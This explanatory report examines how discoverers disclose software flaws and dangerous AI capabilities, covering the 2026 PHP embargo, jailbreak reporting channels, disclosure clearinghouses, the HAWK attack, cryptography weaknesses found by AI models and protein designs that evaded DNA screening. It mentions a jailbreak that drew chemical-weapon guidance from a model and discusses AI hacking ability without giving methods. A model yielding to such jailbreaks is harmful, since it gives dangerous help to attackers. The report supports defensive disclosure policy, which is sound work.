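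The rule gives vendors a strong reason to patch a flaw by day 90, but little reason to patch it on day 40 instead of day 80, because the details stay private for 30 days after the patch either way. Under its 2020 policy, Project Zero waited the full 90 days regardless of when the vendor patched the flaw, so if a vendor finished on day 20, its users had 70 days to update before the details were published.

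Project Zero publishes data on how vendors respond. By 3 November 2026, the deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws it had reported that year, and vendors had fixed 37 of them (80%) in time, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*. Fifteen of the 37 fixes came on day 70 or later, possibly because of the deadline, although some vendors also release patches in batches. Around the start of 2020, the team put the on-time share at 97.7%, according to Security Magazine, but the 2026 sample is small, so the drop may not mean much. Five of the six flaws still unfixed after the deadline were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

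Project Zero has also begun to announce its reports within about a week of telling a vendor, naming the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). This warns companies that build on the product to expect a patch, and makes it harder for the vendor to delay acting on the report. It also creates an attention hazard. On 3 November, 30 of the 44 reports still within their deadlines concerned Apple's code for handling images, so anyone who read the list knew where to look for flaws. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) said he had mixed feelings about the change.

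### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, an embargo on two PHP flaws nearly failed. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

An outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and every possible fix had a drawback. Some would have broken existing websites or made them easier to knock offline, while others needed changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security team worked by consensus and couldn't choose a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. A 90-day deadline might have forced a decision, though perhaps a bad one.

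On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security firm, reported both flaws, and this time there were working attacks. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Calif found them through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. The foundation's security staff made fixing them their top priority and planned to publish the patches at 2pm GMT on 21 October, 71 days after the report. Large web hosts and distributors received the fix in advance.

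The day before the release, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identification numbers, the range of affected versions and an incorrect announcement date. The post also overstated the official severity score. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, notes that even such limited details can help attackers. The user later said they hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

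Calif itself then published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies circulated and sped up other people's attempts to build an attack. PHP's security team confirmed that patches were coming, a day earlier than planned, but it was still packaging them. The team announced that it might end the embargo and release the patches sooner if details of either flaw came out or attacks began. European and British cybersecurity agencies told organisations to get ready, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they waited.

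Early on 21 October Chainguard, one of the distributors that had the patch, released it without waiting for the others. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up and that releasing the patch early was wrong. Lorenc may still have been right that some attackers had a head start, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. But Chainguard's release protected only its own customers, while any attacker could study it to find the flaw in everyone else's servers. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since any distributor with an early copy could have ended the embargo alone.

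Krazit wrote on the day of the release that the process had been exemplary until it broke down at the end. Nine days later Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that the embargo had largely held, because the feared wave of mass hacking hadn't come. Whittaker also thought luck had helped, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. That is hard to settle, because few servers may be hacked after either a successful defence or a false alarm.

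The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might go without the patch. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive updates. Two days after the October release, somebody published another flaw, and users waited almost four weeks for the update expected to fix it (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for the October pair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

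AI made the 71-day embargo riskier, because when several teams with similar tools find the same flaw within months, attackers with such tools may find it too. But a shorter embargo would have given a small, poorly funded team less time to write a fix, and the team didn't get everything right even with 71 days.

### What the method takes for granted

PHP was a hard case, but coordinated disclosure could at least get started. Somebody owned the code, a fix was possible, many users could install it before attackers struck, and publishing the flaw then gave the rest a reason to update. AI systems don't always meet these conditions:

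| | Does someone own the problem? | Is there a fix? | Can it arrive in time? | Does publication then help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The PHP flaws | Yes, the PHP project | Yes | For servers on supported versions | Yes, operators learn that they must update |
| A flaw in one company's hosted model | Yes, the company | Often, perhaps a partial one | Yes, the company updates its own servers | Somewhat, since customers have nothing to install |
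| A flaw shared by many models | Several companies do | Each company needs its own | Only when the slowest company finishes | Yes, but it is dangerous before then |
| A flaw in a model with public weights | Its developer, who can't control the copies | For new versions | Not for people who keep an old copy | It warns honest users and helps dishonest ones |
| A cheaper way to train models | No | No | No | It helps some people prepare and others copy |

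The software disclosure method best suits flaws in hosted models, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer in an afternoon. The PHP project could never do that. But confirming a flaw is harder than with ordinary software, because a model may respond differently each time. A company or an evaluator that tries only a few times can miss a rare bad answer, and the company may then decide that the report was wrong.

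Many reports concern jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, and people disagree about whether these can be fixed. Google says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking one technique is easier than making a model that nobody can trick.

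A flaw shared by many models is harder to keep secret, because more people have to be told, and harder to fix on time. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of fixing it before the embargo ends, the chance that all five will is only 59% (0.9⁵). If any company misses the deadline, the finder must either extend the embargo, which gives attackers longer to discover the flaw, or publish while at least one model is still open to attack.

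Public weights are harder to fix than old versions of PHP because the person who would have to install the fix may be the attacker. Someone who runs an outdated web server is the likely victim of an attack and would probably install a patch if they knew about it, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the version that gives it. A company can impose a fix on that person when the model runs on its servers, but not when they have their own copy.

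The developer's training method meets none of the conditions. A deadline would make her position worse, because deadlines work by threatening a vendor with publication. Here there is no vendor, so she would only be releasing a dangerous method on day 90.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Even for flaws that companies could fix, researchers often don't know where to send a report. In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed copying what works in software. On their standard report form, researchers would state which system has the flaw, when the problem occurred, how to reproduce it and which of the company's policies it breaks. If the flaw is a bad output, they would also state how often it appears, so that the company knows how many times to try reproducing it before dismissing the report.

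Finders also need legal protection. A company's terms of service may forbid automated data collection or reverse engineering, so finding a flaw can violate them. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers without evidence that they broke published testing rules. Companies would also accept anonymous reports and pay for reports of safety flaws, because many existing bounties cover only security.

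The last part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected, including companies that host a model or build products on it. For sensitive flaws, it would set a publication date and handle requests for more time. This would help with shared flaws, because a single body could manage the embargo and the finder wouldn't have to negotiate with each company.

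FLARE-AI, the reporting website mentioned earlier, puts some of this into practice. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

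People reporting flaws wanted a short form, while recipients wanted as much detail as possible. FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to choose the remaining questions. It requires six fields and offers up to 30. The site doesn't keep the report by default. People can download it and send it themselves, or pick recipients from a list of dozens.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the security researchers among them tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form on real flaws they had found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. These sessions improved the form, but they don't show that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its creators leave that question for future work. They also warn that an archive of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, a risk that a site can avoid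 by not storing reports.

The developer could probably file a report with FLARE-AI. It accepts hazards, defined as conditions that may lead to an incident, and a tenfold drop in training costs might count. But she would be expected to name an affected system, and the recipients expect a problem they can fix. She could describe the size of the saving without revealing the method, though a recipient would then find her claim as hard to believe as any funder would.

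### Jailbreaks with no safe route

A better form doesn't help if the company won't accept the report. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading companies before release. They argue that people who find serious jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading companies with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

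In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He used the address the company gives for such problems and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. At Google, the two writers found a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither lets the person reporting a jailbreak explain the method or learn what happened to the report.

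Where a reporting route does exist, finders may have to stay silent permanently about what they report. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both OpenAI and Anthropic require finders to apply to a bounty programme and sign an NDA. Anthropic's NDA covers even problems it has already fixed, unless the company expressly agrees to disclosure. A finder may also be unable to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The company that receives the report grades its severity, often by a standard the finder can't see.

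Here the company asks the finder to sign an NDA, whereas an inventor asks for one to stop a reader from using her idea. The company's NDA removes the pressure that makes a deadline work, because a finder who can never publish can't hurry a slow company. Companies have a good reason to want secrecy before a fix, since a working jailbreak for weapons information could help a terrorist the day it appeared. That reason is much weaker after the fix, at least for a summary that leaves out the prompts and the harmful answers.

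Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also worry about lawsuits, because a written record of a reported danger could later help a victim prove negligence. This is plausible, but a company could equally ignore an email because it has too few staff to answer. Both writers have a professional interest in better disclosure channels, and much of their evidence comes from their own dealings with companies.

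Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model over its cyber capabilities, the company set up a channel for reporting jailbreaks related to hacking. Anyone can report one without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel doesn't cover other jailbreaks or pay for reports.

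Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every company to run something similar all year, to cover biological and chemical dangers as well, and to publish its standard for severity. They also want an independent clearinghouse eventually to grade reports, warn every affected company and the government at the same time, and let finders publish after a limited embargo. Companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the forum to disclose how much.

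### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

A jailbreak is a fault in a product, but *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal by Joe O'Brien and five colleagues, deals with models that are dangerous because they work as intended. It replaces the vendor with "defenders", meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, such as government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, or laboratories that make DNA to order. Defenders can't patch the capability, so they protect whatever it threatens.

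*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes an imaginary case. A company finds partway through training that its model has become far better at breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure. It tells a coordinator inside the US government, which passes the report to CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model. Officials and the company then use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

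This story ends well partly because a model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders to fix. In the proposal's other example, a free biology tool gets better at designing dangerous germs, and governments can only track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

The scheme works only if hostile people either don't know that the capability exists or can't get access to a system that has it. The company in the story could rely on lack of access for a year, because few others could build such a model. The developer with a one-line change can't, since anyone who learns the line can use it. She can rely only on secrecy, which weakens a little with each defender she tells.

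The regulators and chip-rental firms that could use her warning don't need the method, so the coordinator could pass on only the size of the saving and the evidence for it.

The 66 experts consulted for the proposal, including people from government, industry and research, helped identify several reasons why finders stay silent. Companies fear that an official will leak their trade secrets, or that comparing results with a competitor will break competition law. Independent researchers also face legal risks. For example, someone who tests whether a model can work out classified nuclear information might commit a crime if the model succeeds. In 2024, US law did not stop researchers from voluntarily reporting their findings to the government, but there was no clear place to send a report.

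O'Brien and colleagues recommend that Congress create the coordinator, and that either Congress or the president choose which agency leads the response to each danger. They meant to build on the 2023 executive order, since revoked, which required AI companies to report some test results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for a clearinghouse in August 2026, and saw FLARE-AI's link to the CERT Coordination Center as an early step towards one. That link handles flaws, so it would do only part of the coordinator's work.

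Companies have more to lose from this plan than from a flaw-reporting form, because they would be giving a government their most sensitive results. The government also has mixed motives, because an agency that learns of a new way to break into computers may want to keep it for spying, and it can no longer use a weakness once infrastructure operators patch it. The proposal's possible responses include public assurances that the United States won't turn a capability into a weapon, but outsiders would find such a promise hard to check.

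### Early access for defenders

The clearinghouse sends defenders information about a capability, while Aspen Digital's 2026 proposal, Responsible Advanced Access, would give them the capability itself. Before an AI company released a model with strong hacking skills, organisations such as power companies, banks and telephone networks could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

AI companies already do this privately, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and they choose who gets access. According to the proposal, no single company knows enough about every industry's equipment to choose well, so whole sectors could miss out. A bank with early access might also gain an advantage over one without it, and a bank that the AI company turned down couldn't tell whether the reason was risk or a lack of connections.

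They want public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who writes the rules. Participants would have to keep the model secure and share what they learned. Access would come in phases, so that the first group's findings could lead to fixes before more people had the model. The model and the flaws it found would stay confidential.

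The PHP case gives this idea some support, since researchers used restricted models to find the flaws before attackers had anything as good, as far as anyone knows. It also shows that early access has limits, because better tools for finding flaws create more work for the people who fix them, and PHP's security team was already short of people. Aspen Digital's paper accepts that faster discovery raises costs for infrastructure operators, and suggests that governments may have to help pay.

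All four authors work for Comcast, one of the largest American internet providers. They propose to favour organisations whose failure would harm security, the economy or public safety, which probably includes Comcast. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but the maintainers of a small open-source project might write the rule differently. The authors also say that their plan needs no heavy regulation or licences, so an AI company could ignore it and choose its own partners. It would have commercial reasons to do so, because early access is valuable to offer customers.

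The developer couldn't apply to this scheme, since she runs no infrastructure. She couldn't easily offer early access either. Defenders can test their networks with a finished model, but a recipe for cheaper training doesn't help them until somebody pays to build a model with it, and by then another group has the recipe.

She could, however, copy the PHP security team's rule for ending an embargo early. Before telling anyone, she could write down which events would end the embargo, such as another researcher publishing the same method or good evidence that a company was already using it. Secrecy would protect much less after such an event, so she could give regulators and chip-rental firms the full details without waiting for a deadline.

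## What have developers done when AI revealed a dangerous capability?

Large AI companies have faced the same decision as the developer in the running example. In four cases since 2023, they differed widely in whom they told, what they held back and for how long.

### HAWK, a design that nobody used yet

A digital signature lets a computer check that a website or message comes from whoever it names. A large enough quantum computer could break most of today's signature schemes, so in 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, called for new designs that would resist such a computer. One of these designs, HAWK, was still a candidate in 2026, after two rounds of expert review over two years.

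Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage fees, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would have removed much of its appeal.

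Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published a full paper with working demonstration code, and the news went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The finding had been kept from the public for four to eight weeks. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

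Publication was easy to justify in this case because no product used HAWK, so no user was at risk. NIST also publishes its candidates so that people will attack them before anyone relies on them. In an earlier NIST contest, an attack completely broke one candidate in an hour on a laptop. The weeks of silence probably helped the designers most, by giving them time to check the attack and decide what to do.

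Anthropic did hold back details of some other results, including attacks on weakened versions of several ciphers, mostly because it was still checking them. The model took about a week to find one such attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. Anthropic also raised the harder question of how researchers should react if a model found a weakness that attackers could use immediately.

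### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the cryptographic systems have. Both companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

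By then the public already knew of a problem, because on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

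A repair exists, but installing it everywhere takes years. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in June President Trump had ordered organisations to move their most important systems to it by 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for signatures. PHP's security team barely managed to keep its two flaws quiet for 71 days. Nobody could expect to keep a discovery like this completely secret until 2030, particularly when the people who must replace the old systems need a reason to hurry.

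New encryption also can't protect messages that were recorded before the switch. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. The only protection left for those messages is that nobody can yet carry out the attack, which is a reason to withhold the method even after most systems have moved.

### How much did the silence hide?

Within hours of the NSA's notice, Filippo Valsorda, an outsider who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, tried to work out what the companies had found. He compared the algorithms that the NSA wanted operators to remove with those it would tolerate for a while. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought that RSA, the other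 common method, might do as a stopgap.

He may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any of these algorithms as broken, and that none of them is approved for US national security systems. But the security writer Bruce Schneier also heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves was "broken", though Schneier notes that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

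The agencies could hardly have avoided giving such clues, because defenders need a list of what to replace and attackers can use the same list to decide where to look. The agencies accepted this attention hazard to get the migration started.

The silence also caused problems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST named no algorithms, that people who knew the details had promised secrecy, and that everyone else had to rely on hints. He feared that frightened organisations would rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline. The hints also misled people. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's warning to papers Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI later said the warning and the papers were unrelated.

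Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to use for spying, though he doesn't claim to know. The companies took their discovery to an agency whose job includes breaking codes, and critics of a government clearinghouse worry about this conflict of interest. The NSA did urge everyone to fix the problem, but that doesn't show whether it already knew about it.

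### Where the accounts differ

The accounts agree that the companies' discovery was real. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The official statements differ in how serious they make the threat sound. The NSA's own release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), describes a "significant threat", while the three agencies together saw no "immediate and widespread threat". These statements don't contradict each other, because the first phrase covers the discoveries and future quantum computers together. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing, told organisations to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were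 affected. But according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common form of RSA.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This would reconcile most of the above, since an attack that is possible in principle but still too expensive to run would justify both the calm statements and the hurry. Prince's advice might then be a simple precaution, because organisations have to replace RSA eventually anyway.

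Accounts differ most on whether the US government asked developers to pause their research. According to Faisal, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration more broadly. He adds that Google had also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention a pause in their statement. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

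Part of this may be a disagreement about what counts as a pause. Officials who asked a company to move dangerous work into a small, secure team might not call that a pause, but the researchers left outside the team probably would. According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. That is consistent with a government request, but OpenAI could also have made the decision alone.

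### Should the research stop?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports keeping the details secret but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) argues that people trust cryptographic systems because experts have spent decades attacking them in the open. She welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that defenders may need time before a discovery becomes public. But she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and warns that if legitimate researchers slow down, someone less friendly may find a weakness first.

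The case supports her on this point. Two companies separately found weaknesses, within months of each other as far as anyone can tell, so a third group could probably do the same with a comparable model.

A pause makes more sense as a protection against theft. Goldwasser's argument is about rivals who would make the discovery themselves, but VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. A rival whose models are a year behind might make the discovery much sooner by stealing files from a company that had gone ahead with the research. If the company hadn't done the research, it would have no such files to steal.

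The reported plan for a small team would reduce the risk of theft without ending the research, so it is closer to Goldwasser's position than the word "pause" suggests. It would still cut the researchers off from outside critics, who are central to her argument. She also has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

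Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, where they also announced new safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards may also hinder independent cryptographers who attack cryptographic systems to test them.

The danger from the results in Anthropic's lattice papers was remote. The company shared the results on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of academic and industry cryptographers, and published them two weeks later. The main result was a new attack, designed for a quantum computer, on the kind of mathematics behind NIST's post-quantum standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs to break the smallest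 versions of those standards. Older attacks need less computation but are still hopeless in practice.

Within about a week, Anthropic published an attack that nobody could run and refused to describe another that might be usable. CIRG expects people to improve the lattice attack soon, which is an argument for publishing it now, while organisations can still choose larger keys or combine two kinds of cryptography. The group would also like AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. These records would help defenders decide which systems to trust, but they would also save attackers from wasting time on the strong ones, so companies may prefer to share them privately.

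### A hacking model that defenders got first

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model to be far better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to secure their software. Anthropic later wrote that the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tested it on, including several major cryptographic libraries.

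Companies that sell AI have reasons to describe their products as powerful, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

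This difference affects how much defenders gain from early access, because they mainly need to know that a flaw exists, while attackers need a working exploit. If the model improved mostly at exploiting, releasing it freely would have helped attackers more than defenders, which supports Anthropic's caution. But it also suggests that Glasswing's members gained less than the word "leap" implies. They probably still gained something, because a working exploit can persuade people to fix a flaw they have neglected, as happened with PHP.

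The seven months are also a rough estimate of how long the head start could last. If other companies' models kept improving at the old rate, they would have caught up by about November 2026. Anthropic ended its strict restriction on this level of ability after about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, and relied on safeguards to separate honest users from attackers. These safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

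### Proteins that DNA screening missed

The fourth case began at Microsoft in 2023. Many companies that make custom DNA first check each order against known dangerous sequences, such as toxin genes. AI design programs can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape stays much the same. Screening software that searches for known sequences might then let the order through.

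*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of four screening tools. The researchers used freely available software to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the variants through each tool. Results varied widely, and one tool missed most of the variants. Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers had to estimate from predicted shapes which ones might still work.

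The researchers told DNA companies, biosecurity specialists and the makers of the screening tools about the problem, and kept it confidential for about ten months while the group worked on repairs. Three of the four tools received updates. Afterwards the tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, but that figure covers only the kinds of redesign the group tried. People can still order DNA from companies that don't screen.

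The journal Science published the work in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds that material, sorted by hazard. Researchers who want it must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. Anyone can read that the weakness existed and how well the repairs worked, while people who build screening tools can apply for the rest. Microsoft also gave IBBIS money to keep the arrangement running, which addresses the problem that information may still need protecting after the organisation holding it closes. Conjecture's policy had no such protection when the company wound down.

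### Why the choices differed

| Discovery | Was the target in use? | Was there a repair? | Could others find it? | What stayed secret, and for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack on HAWK | No | The designers could withdraw it | Yes, with a similar model | Everything, for four to eight weeks |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography | Yes, across the internet | Yes, but it takes years to install | Yes, two companies did so separately | Methods and dates, with no announced end |
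| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Yes, most software | One flaw at a time | Yes, probably within months | The model, until a similar one came out with safeguards |
| Proteins that evade screening | Yes, at DNA companies | Yes, a software update | Yes, with free software | Everything for about ten months, then the sensitive data |

Whether the target was in use explains the finders' different choices much better than the chance of rediscovery, since rediscovery was likely in all four cases. Anthropic could publish everything after a few weeks because nobody used HAWK. DNA companies were using the screening tools, and secrecy lasted about as long as the repairs took.

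Rediscovery does limit how long a secret is worth keeping. For the screening tools, ten months was short enough that the weakness seems to have been fixed before anyone else exposed it. Fixing the cryptography of the whole internet will probably take longer than the secret can be kept, which is a good reason to warn everyone at once and withhold only the method.

Microsoft's researchers could give a general warning while withholding the data that would help somebody misuse the capability. Anthropic couldn't divide Mythos Preview in the same way, because the skill that helps defenders find flaws also helps attackers, so it had to choose who could use the model.

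All four cases come from companies that chose to tell somebody what they had found. A company that found a dangerous capability and kept quiet, or used it, would not appear in the table. The cases are therefore better evidence of what careful disclosure can look like than of how companies usually behave.

### What someone without government contacts could have done

An independent developer could have disclosed the HAWK attack almost as well as Anthropic did. The designers of a public candidate are easy to find, and NIST runs an open mailing list for comments. She could have sent them the attack and code to run it, waited a few weeks and then posted it. Finding the attack would have been harder, since she would have needed $100,000 and a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

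A developer reporting the weaknesses in current cryptography would have struggled to know whom to email first, because the mathematics has no owner and no single company could have repaired everything. CIRG now offers advice on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected, and lists a contact address and 21 members. A developer could write to CIRG or one of its members, saying what kind of system is affected and offering a demonstration. That first message should leave out the method and ask who would read the next one.

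But the group appeared only in late November, although the companies had been talking to the government since the summer. Before then, she would have had to pick a cryptographer and hope for a reply. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's website doesn't explain how it chooses cases, how it will publish findings or whether it has any formal authority.

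A developer would also have to be careful about hints. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the committee's founding online while rumours of a breakthrough were spreading, and then had to explain that his post was not a coded announcement. People who read that much into a new committee might start searching for the discovery if a developer wrote publicly that she had "found something about encryption".

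Even if the experts had believed her, a developer could not have persuaded eight technology companies to issue a warning. She would have needed CIRG's members, or a coordinator such as CERT, to pass her message to people who could persuade them. She might then have had to stay silent for years, without the companies' influence over what the government said and when.

A lone developer with an unusually good hacking tool, in a position like Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, could run a much smaller version of Glasswing. She could keep the only copy on her own machine, use it on one widely used project at a time with the maintainers' consent, and send them the flaws through their normal reporting address. She couldn't cover much software this way. Understaffed maintainers might not welcome fifty reports at once, so it would help to send the worst flaws first and suggest a fix for each. If she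 heard that criminals had a similar tool, she would have a reason to share hers with defenders.

A lone developer could most easily do harm in the protein case, by trying to prove that the weakness was real. She could have suspected it from home, because the design software was free, but testing it properly required the cooperation of the companies that make screening tools. Ordering the DNA to see whether it passed screening could have been dangerous and perhaps criminal. She would have done better to write to one of those companies and describe the type of weakness without attaching any sequences. Microsoft's name probably helped its researchers get an answer, and a stranger might have had to write to several companies before one took her seriously. Today she could start with IBBIS, which already has a way to store such data and staff who can assess it.

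There is no fix for her own discovery, the cheaper training method. The closest match is the cryptography case, where the companies kept the method to themselves and let the government warn the people who had to prepare. They could do that because officials already believed them.

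## How do the rules for dangerous capabilities differ from those for intellectual property?

Even if officials believed the developer, she would have to decide what kind of secret she has. If her training method is property, she should share it in whatever way gets her paid. If it is a dangerous capability, she should share it in whatever way does the least harm, even if that costs her the sale. The two approaches give different answers to most practical questions:

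| | Intellectual property | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a leak? | The owner | Anyone the capability could hurt |
| Who may consent to sharing? | The owner | No single person, including the discoverer |
| Can money repair the harm? | Usually, through damages or royalties | Often not |
| What does independent discovery change? | A patent holder can still sue, but the owner of a trade secret can't | Secrecy protects people less, and a warning becomes more urgent |
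| When should secrecy end? | When the owner chooses, or when a patent office publishes | When defences are ready, or when the secret no longer protects anyone |
| Who should hear first? | A buyer or investor, preferably one who has signed an NDA | Whoever can reduce the harm |

### Who can agree to the risk?

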